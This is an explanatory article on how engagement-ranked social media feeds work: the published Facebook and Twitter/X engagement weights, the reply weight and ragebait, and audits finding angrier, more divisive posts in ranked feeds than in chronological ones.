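# Feedback loops between engagement-ranked feeds and what users learn to share

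## What is the feedback loop between a ranked feed and its users?

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, with the newest at or near the top. Most large platforms now use a statistical model to estimate how likely each reader is to react to each post, and they show the posts with the highest estimates first. Recorded reactions (likes, replies, shares, clicks, time spent looking) are usually called engagement, and ordering a feed by predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking.

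A ranked feed and its users can form a feedback loop. Readers react to some posts more than others, the platform learns from those reactions what to show, and authors notice which of their posts did well. Their next posts, and the reactions to them, then go back into the ranking system. Researchers worry about this loop mainly because angry and hostile posts tend to draw many reactions. If people write more of whatever draws reactions, a ranked feed might gradually teach ordinary users to write angrier posts than they otherwise would. How far this happens, and how much of it comes from the ranking, is still in dispute.

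Much of the evidence concerns Twitter, which changed its name to X in July 2023. "Twitter" below means the platform before the change and "X" the platform after it.

### How a post gets into a feed

The order of a feed matters because few people reach the end of it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. His essay describes a ranking procedure that is nearly the same in outline on every platform, though the details vary.

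In an invented example, Maria photographs the stop her bus no longer serves and posts the picture with a complaint about the council. Her neighbour Tom, who follows her, opens the app that evening.

The platform first gathers candidates, the posts that Tom could see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this pool inventory. On Facebook it holds new posts, and older posts with new activity, from Tom's friends, the Pages he follows and the Groups he has joined. Platforms also bring in posts from strangers. Twitter said in 2023 that it picked about 1,500 candidates per request from hundreds of millions of posts, and that on average half of the finished feed came from accounts the reader did not follow. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the code X published in 2025 gathers about 1,700. The code also drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the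 reader has already seen. Maria's post is three hours old and new to Tom, so it stays in.

Next, a model predicts how Tom will react to each candidate. In Narayanan's summary, it bases the prediction on how people like Tom have reacted to posts like Maria's. Likeness depends mainly on past behaviour, so two people count as alike if they have reacted to many of the same posts. The model produces a separate probability for each kind of reaction. X's 2025 code has 15 per post, and Facebook's feed draws on more than 100 prediction models. Any single prediction is poor. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Over millions of readers, though, the predictions are accurate enough to separate posts that draw reactions from posts that do not.

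The platform then has to turn many probabilities into one number. It multiplies each by an engagement weight, a figure that sets how much that kind of reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X (2026) gives the same formula in the notes to its released code, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking an author or reporting a post. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. The model predicts a 5% chance that Tom will like Maria's complaint, a 4% chance that he will reply and a 0.05% chance that he will report it. The score is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.40. His cousin's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so its score is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The feed ranks Maria's post above the photo, although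 Tom is four times as likely to like the photo.

If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 5, the score of Maria's post falls to 0.20 and the photo's to 0.25. The photo now ranks above Maria's post, although the model's predictions of what Tom will do haven't changed. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating the reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting their worth, which is the company's judgment. The actual weights that Twitter published in 2023 were far from equal.

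Finally, the platform sorts the candidates by score and makes adjustments, such as spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements. Twitter ran this whole procedure about five billion times a day in 2023, taking less than 1.5 seconds each time.

Companies want people to come back to their feeds, and they want money from advertising, but neither goal is specific enough to determine which post to show a user next. They use engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for those goals, because they can record whether a user replies to a post. Meta also surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to make further predictions, so engagement is the main signal in a ranked feed but not the only one.

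### The four links

The loop has four links.

1. Ranking raises posts that the model expects to provoke reactions. This follows from the formula. Reactions that a post has already received can also lift it further: Meta explains that if many people have interacted positively with an Instagram post, it will appear higher in a person's feed. The formula alone does not settle which posts benefit. If Tom's neighbours mostly replied to recipes, recipes would rise.

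2. Wider showing brings the authors of those posts more social reward, that is, more likes, replies, shares and followers. A person who never sees a post cannot like it, and position within the feed counts too. On a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, *Paper Skygest* (2026) found strong effects of a post's position on how often people liked or reposted it. The link is still a loose one. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned in a separate Knight First Amendment Institute article against reading this as two to four times the audience. The gain in reach could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post.

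3. Authors learn from the reward what to post. Psychologists call the general process reward learning: a person repeats actions that earned more than expected and drops those that earned less. If Maria's usual posts get five likes and her complaint gets sixty, she may complain again. On Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote posts up or down, earlier research that *The Language of Approval* (2025) summarizes found that people who received many upvotes or an award went on to post things that earned more approval than they would have otherwise. Facebook's own ranking counts on something similar. Among its predictions is the chance that a reader's reaction will encourage the person who runs a Page to share more, and for Groups there is a matching prediction about the other members. A list of models gives no idea of how big the effect is, but it does show that Meta thinks reactions can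 bring forth posts.

4. The new posts and reactions become the material for the next ranking. They enter by two routes. Maria's second complaint joins the inventory, so there is now one more complaint for the system to choose from. Tom's reply to the first one joins the record from which the model learns. Twitter wrote in 2023 that its ranking model was "continuously trained" on users' interactions, and X's 2026 system works out what is relevant to a reader from the history of what that reader liked, replied to and shared. These records pile up quickly. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves more than half a million of them.

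The loop isn't specific to anger. It could also teach people to post jokes, and it can discourage hostile posts if enough readers block or report them and the company gives those reactions a heavy negative weight. Some parts of the loop don't need an algorithm. People got likes before feeds were ranked, and presumably learned from them. Before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, a post could already spread widely as one person after another shared it. It is harder to tell how much ranking adds to what people would have taught one another anyway.

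Researchers have mostly studied the links in this loop separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It is strongest for the ranking, because companies describe how they rank posts and outsiders can compare the resulting feeds. Experiments can test how position affects engagement. Posts near the top may get more likes simply because the system put the best matches first, so *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit page with the same posts in different positions. It is harder to show that authors learn from engagement, because someone who earns many likes and then posts more of the same may have been heading that way already or may be responding to that week's news.

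The complete loop is harder to study than its parts. Narayanan judged that researchers were not close to being able to fully observe and explain these loops, because their methods were immature and platforms gave them too little access. Some researchers have since begun to build small loops themselves. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which the ranking updates as participants respond to it. The experiment is about the polarization of audiences and doesn't cover what authors learn to write.

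### The chronological feed as a baseline

Researchers usually measure the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Much of the evidence comes from audits, which measure from outside the platform what it shows to real or simulated users. An audit might collect the top posts from Tom's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment and count the angry posts in each. Amplification is how much more of a kind of post people see under one ranking than under a stated baseline, so if Tom's ranked feed has more angry posts, the ranking amplifies anger relative to the chronological feed.

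Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is practical because some platforms have offered both. Facebook has a tab that lists the newest posts first, and Twitter let its users switch to a chronological feed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. The comparison also holds constant whom a person follows. Without it, an auditor who found Tom's feed full of angry posts could not tell whether the ranking had picked them or Tom simply followed angry people.

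Ranking has also influenced the chronological feed that serves as the baseline. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds and explained why. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the algorithm has influenced the follow lists from which the chronological feed draws. Authors may also have learned to write what the ranking rewards. Both influences would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so the measured difference would understate the total effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues raise the possibility of such an underestimate for the effect on authors, and add that only experiments over time could settle how the effects change.

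Another difficulty is that the two feeds differ in more than their order. A ranked feed includes strangers' posts, while a chronological one generally includes them only when a followed account has reposted them. A gap between the two feeds may therefore come from the strangers' posts, the sorting, or both. The chronological feed is a convenient reference point but not a neutral one, since accounts that post twenty times a day fill more of it than accounts that post once a week.

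### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Studies of feeds measure all sorts of things, such as the anger in a post on a rating scale or a reader's feelings about the other political party. To put these on a common footing, researchers often report a standardized effect: the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual values typically spread around their average. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the SD comes from the chronological feed:

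effect in SD = (average in the ranked feed − average in the chronological feed) ÷ SD in the chronological feed

For example, the SD of height among adult men in one country is roughly 7 centimetres. If the men of one town are on average 1.4 centimetres taller than those of the next, the difference is 0.2 SD, which a visitor would not notice. A man picked at random from the taller town will be taller than one picked at random from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the towns were the same. If the difference is 0.5 SD, or 3.5 centimetres, the figure is about 64%.

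An effect of 0.2 SD on the anger of posts means that the two feeds overlap heavily, but posts in the ranked one are slightly angrier on average. This figure alone is not enough to work out how many angry posts a person sees in a day, because that also depends on how common they were to begin with. To find out whether this small difference builds up or fades over thousands of posts, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

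## What have Facebook and Twitter revealed about the weight of a reply, a share or an angry reaction?

Companies seldom publish their engagement weights, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from Facebook and Twitter. Facebook's weights became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to journalists and the US authorities. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023 and a new set in August 2026. On both platforms, a comment or reply counted many times as much as a like.

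### Facebook's points for interaction

On 11 January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in a post titled *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that got people talking to each other, especially friends and relatives, over videos and articles that people watched or read without responding. Facebook called the goal "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that contact with people they care about is better for users' well-being than passive scrolling, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site because of the change.

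*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, described how Facebook turned this goal into a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned five, and a comment or reshare that Facebook classed as significant earned thirty. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The feed then favoured posts that Facebook's models predicted would earn many points.

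A post with 100 likes and nothing else gets 100 points on this scale. A post with 10 likes, 5 angry reactions and 4 significant comments gets 10 + 25 + 120 = 155 points, even if all four comments are insults.

Hagey and Horwitz quote internal memos in which Facebook data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told other employees that the ranking change had pushed them towards negative messages, and one party in Poland estimated that the proportion of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. This is a direct account of parties changing what they post because of a ranking change, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users, because parties employ professionals to track how their posts perform. In spring 2020 Facebook removed one boost for posts likely to spread through long chains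 of reshares, but only for posts about politics and health. According to the same article, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced the history of the angry reaction in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021). They used the leaked documents and interviews with employees, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Facebook added five emoji (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the like button in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation,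 toxicity and low-quality news.

Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018. In 2020 it cut all the emoji to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to two. Merrill and Oremus report that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and used Facebook as much as before. Facebook's own data scientists measured this, and the public has only the newspaper's summary of their work. It is still some of the best evidence on the weights, because the company changed them and measured the effects.

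The change had a visible effect even though people seldom used the angry reaction. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry clicks a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have been worth about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of what the likes were worth. They still mattered because they were concentrated on a small set of posts, which a weight of five lifted well above the others. Setting the weight to zero did not affect angry comments. If the 2018 scale still applied, a furious comment of some length still earned thirty points, because a count of comments does not record their tone.

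Facebook disputed the conclusions that reporters drew from the documents. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, told the Washington Post that the company worked to understand which content gave people bad experiences and to show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Stone's point is fair, but the memos were about the narrower question of which posts the new weights favoured. In August 2021, before the leaks appeared, Facebook had announced that it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

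### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but the code did not include the weights. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that Twitter keeps them separate because it adjusts them often, while the code changes slowly. The code has placeholders of 0.0 instead, according to the notes to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool for trying out the formula. Twitter gave the real values in the README, an explanatory file, for the model that scores posts. Narayanan called this the first time that a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

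Twitter changed its file of weights within days. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found an early version, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported his reading that a reply was worth 27 retweets. In the version dated 5 April 2023, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once, so the company may have halved the weight. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised values by their names in the configuration. The table gives the April version in full.

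| What the model predicts the reader will do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Retweet it | 1 |
| Reply to it | 13.5 |
| Reply, and have the author engage with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post there | 12 |
| Open the conversation under the post and like or reply there | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
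| Ask to see the post or author less often, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

These weights apply to the probability of each reaction, and people like posts far more often than they reply to them. A weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like therefore doesn't mean that Twitter valued one reply at 27 likes. It means that the two contribute equally to a post's score when a like is 27 times as probable as a reply. According to the README, Twitter originally set the weights so that each reaction would contribute about the same amount to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

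The formula therefore gives the biggest boost to posts that draw an unusual number of replies for their likes. Arguments can do this, as can questions and requests for advice, such as asking neighbours to recommend a plumber.

### Two posts under the same weights

An example with invented probabilities shows how much these weights can matter. Suppose a reader follows two people, one who has posted a pleasant picture of a garden and one who has posted a provocative claim about cyclists.

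| Predicted reaction | Weight | Pleasant post | Points | Provocative post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0005 | −0.037 | 0.003 | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.60** |

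The provocative post scores more than three times as high, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it and six times as likely to ask to see less of it. The difference comes from the two reply rows, which supply 0.78 of its 0.82 positive points. A formula that counted only likes and retweets would have ranked the garden post first, with 0.07 points to the provocative post's 0.04.

Negative feedback lowers the provocative post's score, and its weight is large. To bring the score down to 0.18, the chance of negative feedback would have to rise from 0.3% to about 0.9%, or nearly one reader in a hundred. Reports weigh even more. If the chance of negative feedback stayed at 0.3%, a 0.11% chance of a report, or roughly one reader in 870, would lower the score by the same amount.

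Whether these weights favor hostile posts therefore depends on how many people mute, block or report for each person who argues. A reader who replies that the claim about cyclists is nonsense raises the post and others like it, and the formula doesn't account for whether they regret being drawn in. Asking to see less of it lowers the post, but that takes a couple of taps and gives no satisfaction.

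### What the weights cannot show

Outsiders cannot use the code Twitter released to find out why a particular post reached a particular person, or whether Twitter amplifies a certain kind of post. A post's score depends on the weight of a reply, which is public, and on the model's estimates of who will reply to what, which are not. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them because both would expose users' private behaviour. Musk said on the day of the release, in a post that Bekavac and Mayer reproduce, that any interested person could now work out "with reasonable accuracy" what Twitter would show to users, but Narayanan thought this was wrong.

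Narayanan adds that the data matters much more than the code. Models with different designs will recommend similar things if they are trained on the same records of behaviour, but models that share a design will not if their records differ. If a platform's users mostly reply in order to argue, a model trained on their behaviour will associate replies with arguments, and the released files would not show this.

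As with the boost for paying subscribers, a score three times as high does not mean three times the audience. Only Twitter could measure how a weight affects a post's reach, by changing the weight for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest.

Many people noticed a label called "author_is_republican" in the code Twitter released in 2023, but the code did not support confident conclusions about it. Observers told Fortune (2023) that the code did not show how Twitter used the label and left out much of what a reader would need to judge it.

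Narayanan still found the formula useful, and he saw two good signs in it. Negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the system what they didn't want. The formula also appeared not to count dwell time, the seconds a reader pauses on a post while scrolling. He considered it a bad signal because people slow down for things they would never choose to see, much as drivers slow down for an accident.

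### X's releases in 2026

Musk promised new code on 10 January 2026, and X's engineering team announced its release on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026). X had replaced the ranking model. According to Li and Gao, the 2023 version used several thousand features describing the reader, the author, the post and their past engagement. The new model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from its sister company xAI's Grok language model. It relies on the reader's past reactions instead, and X wrote in the notes to the code that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature".

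X updated the code on 15 May, and Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, found that it still used a hand-tuned weighted sum of 22 predicted actions. The May notes gave the formula but not the weights, though X did add a small trained model, about three gigabytes, that outsiders could run.

Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research objected in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the switch made the system harder to inspect. A programmer can find a hand-written rule that favours some kind of post, but if a model has learned the same preference from years of users' reactions, it doesn't appear in any line of code. The institute was particularly worried that populist and far-right accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions by using insults and emotional language. Neither the code nor the model's weights can confirm this, because it is a claim about what people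 react to.

X published its working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the longest list. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the repository, gives the same values for likes, replies, copied links and reports. So does Social Media Today, which relied on Business Insider's reading of the code.

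| Predicted reaction | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote the post | no separate weight | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | no separate weight | 5 |
| Copy its link | no separate weight | 20 |
| Follow the author | no separate weight | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74, together with mute and block | −43.2 |
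| Mute the author | as above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

On X, a predicted reply now counts ten times as much as a predicted like, down from 27 times, and a predicted link copy counts forty times as much as a like. JOPR reports that X explained in the code that the weights account for how often people take each action. Few people copy links, so that prediction needs a large multiplier to affect the score.

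Dividing the penalty for a report, 234, by the weight of a like, 0.5, gives 468, and people began to repeat the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August, Antipov writes, X's developers added an explanation that the weights multiply the probability that a particular reader will act, not the number of people who already have. They also wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so predicted reports lower the average post's score by less than half as much as predicted likes raise it. A group of users who report a post to bury it will also achieve less than they may hope, because their reports mostly affect what X recommends to people who behave like them. X ignores reports for this purpose if the person did not see the post in their home feed. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still have consequences in moderation systems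 outside the formula.

The August code does count dwell time. Each second that the model predicts a reader will spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score, according to JOPR. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, almost as much as a 10% chance of a like, although the real balance depends on how X scales the prediction. A reader who spends half a minute on an infuriating post may therefore have helped it spread, even without interacting with it.

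After adding up each post's score, X adjusts the scores. It multiplies them by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. If one author has several posts competing for a place in the feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones less, but never below 25%. To help people with small audiences, X can also lift one recent post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. For an ordinary user, that might be the main way to reach strangers without first provoking a reaction from friends.

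Sweta Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X left out of the release the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, because it feared that spammers would exploit them. Narayanan's main objection still applies because the code comes with synthetic data, so outsiders can experiment with it but can't see what it predicts for a real reader.

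### The reply weight and ragebait

Under the 2026 weights, the pleasant garden post narrowly outscores the provocative cyclist post, reversing the earlier result. With the same invented probabilities, and all negative feedback treated as taps on "not interested", the garden post scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.025 − 0.022 = 0.073 and the cyclist post scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.060. These scores leave out the term for replies that the author engages with, because the published lists give no weight for it. If the annoyed readers blocked the author instead, which carries a smaller penalty, the provocative post would lead again by 0.10 to 0.08.

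On 18 August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry enough to respond, and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He was responding to press coverage of a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, which found that the posts people reply to often clash with their stated values. Bier said that the month before, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media reported his statement in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X did not respond to the site's request for comment.

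The first half of the claim is easier to believe. A former executive has little to gain from admitting that the company's product fed people posts that made them angry, and the mechanism he describes follows from the published formula. No outsider has verified the second half, the drop in ragebait. Bier did not say how X identifies ragebait, over what period it measured the drop or which users it looked at. An Engadget reporter wrote in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that their own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed cannot settle the question.

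The published code contains a change that resembles the one Bier described, but it is smaller. When the reader and a post's author follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen times. JOPR notes that the bonus applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts. Bier had announced a boost for mutual follows on 13 July. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes his reason, which was that friends had been missing from people's replies, making the reply section feel like "a battleground" full of strangers. The part of his post that Engadget quotes does not mention ragebait.

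Under these invented numbers, this version raises the garden picture, posted by a mutual follow, from 0.073 to 0.15. A stranger's provocative post scores 0.045 after the 0.75 multiplier. Friends' posts would therefore push strangers' provocations down the feed, and if most ragebait comes from strangers, people on X would see much less of it. But when a mutual follow writes the provocative post, it scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.51, more than three times the garden picture's score, because the larger weight applies to all predicted replies, friendly or angry. An ordinary user who wanted to be seen by friends would have more to gain than before from starting an argument with them.

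## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more angry and divisive posts than chronological ones?

Audits of Twitter and X have repeatedly found that engagement-ranked feeds show more angry and divisive posts than chronological ones. The evidence comes from comparing people's ranked and chronological feeds, because the effect can't be determined from the published ranking weights alone. Two audits with quite different methods found roughly a third more hostile posts in the ranked feeds. Such posts were a minority in both feeds, so the increase amounts to three to five extra posts per hundred. Evidence about other platforms is much more limited.

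### Twitter in February 2023

Researchers already knew that emotional posts on Twitter tended to receive more engagement, but not how much the ranking contributed to this. To find out, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans over two weeks in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts from their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers asked Twitter's data service for the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. On average, two or three posts appeared in both lists.

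The participants then judged the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed and how much the post made them feel each of those emotions. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Some people took part up to four times, so the data cover 1,730 pairs of feeds.

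The table gives the main results. Emotion scores run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and partisanship scores from 0 (moderate) to 2 (far left or far right). Non-political posts count as zero for partisanship, hostility and feelings about the other side.

| What participants judged | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
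| Anger expressed, political posts only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.23 |
| Happiness expressed | 1.31 | 1.33 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Posts with out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

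Average anger was more than 50% higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, but it was below "slightly" in both because most posts express little anger. The difference was larger among political posts. Readers found anger in 62% of the political posts Twitter's ranking chose and 52% of those in the chronological feed.

The ranked feed showed about three more posts per hundred expressing out-group animosity than the chronological feed. A separate 2023 audit of Twitter by Paul Bouchaud, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi found that people viewed an average of 30 posts per session. If the rates in the first ten posts hold through the thirtieth, someone would see about 3.5 such posts per session in the ranked feed and 2.6 in the chronological one. A person who opened the app five times a day would see four or five more of them a day in the ranked feed.

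The effects in SD look bigger than this partly because Milli and colleagues used the SD of participants' feed averages, each taken over about ten posts. These averages vary far less than single posts do. An effect of 0.47 SD therefore means that the ranked feed was noticeably angrier than feeds usually are, not that a typical post in it was much angrier than a typical post in the chronological feed.

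Twitter's ranked feed showed about as many political posts as the chronological feed, but the ones it picked were angrier. It also showed far fewer posts from news outlets, which publish so often that they fill much of a chronological feed. Some of the extra anger may come from people's opinions replacing headlines, although the researchers did not test this.

The researchers had expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings on whether people come back. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This was the only one of the five preregistered main hypotheses that the data did not support. Readers reported their reactions to one post at a time, so their answers cannot show whether the feelings last. Testing that requires experiments on people's feeds, such as those in which Gauthier,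 Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithm on or off. In another, on Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility towards the other party.

### Did readers want the angrier posts?

Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking chose more emotional posts than the chronological baseline. But Milli and colleagues point out that, even when a comparison holds constant whom people follow, the ranking may be choosing the posts people want from those accounts. Someone might follow a columnist for her furious posts about the railways and have no interest in her holiday pictures. A ranking that picked out the furious posts would give that reader a choice of posts that following her account does not.

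To test this, the audit measured stated preferences (what people say they want) rather than revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests). On a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), participants gave posts from the ranked feed an average of 0.53 and posts from the chronological feed 0.51, a difference of 0.06 SD. But they wanted political posts from the ranked feed less than those from the chronological feed (0.47 against 0.52, a difference of 0.18 SD).

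The differences are small, and people on average wanted even the political posts that the ranking chose. People preferred the ranked feed only slightly, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that they spent more time on the platform with it. If that extra time meant that Twitter had found the posts people valued most, they should have clearly preferred the ranked feed. For politics, the ranking seems to have chosen posts that people reacted to but, on reflection, would rather have seen less of.

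Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. They kept the ten posts that each participant wanted most out of the twenty or so they had rated, and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity, and more happiness.

Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and animosity came from removing posts by the other side. A left-leaning reader's re-ranked feed loses the posts in which people on the right insult the left, but keeps about as many of the posts in which people on the left insult the right. The re-ranked feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving readers' opinions of the other side. Despite its angry posts, Twitter's feed drew slightly more of its political posts from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% compared with 11%).

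The researchers found a partial way round this. Many posts tied because there were only three possible answers, so they tried breaking ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity. That greatly reduced hostile posts without giving people more posts from their own side. They present all of the re-ranking as exploratory. It used only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement, so it could not show someone a civil post from the other side unless one was already among them.

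Stated preferences do not always favour people's own side. According to Milli and colleagues, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it.

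The sample also has weaknesses. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). They also had to be willing to install an extension and spend about half an hour rating posts. The political skew matters less than it might, because partisanship and out-group animosity rose for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, though the right-leaning group had only 188 people. Participants may also have misjudged how the posts' authors felt, but labeling the same posts with GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results.

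The audit's main limitation is that it compares the feeds at one point in time, so it doesn't capture how the ranking may have already influenced what people wrote and whom they followed.

### X in autumn 2024

Two later audits looked at X around the 2024 US presidential election. X has a ranked feed, For You, and a second feed, Following, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, with recent posts first.

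In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked whether the posts that X promotes reflect what the reader cares about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants installed an extension that collected both feeds, and they completed a survey that psychologists use to score people on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts for the same values and compared the two sets of scores.

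Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their own values, but the posts that X amplified did not. Overall, the more a post clashed with a reader's values, the more likely X was to promote it. X tended to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable or protecting nature.

In an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff, three of the researchers attribute the mismatch to replies. People mostly respond to posts by liking them, and many of the posts they like fit their values. Replies make up only 6.8% of interactions, and people often reply to object. X's ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, so it learned most from the posts that people argued with. The researchers write that people also engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with, and only the replies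 leaned towards disagreement. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

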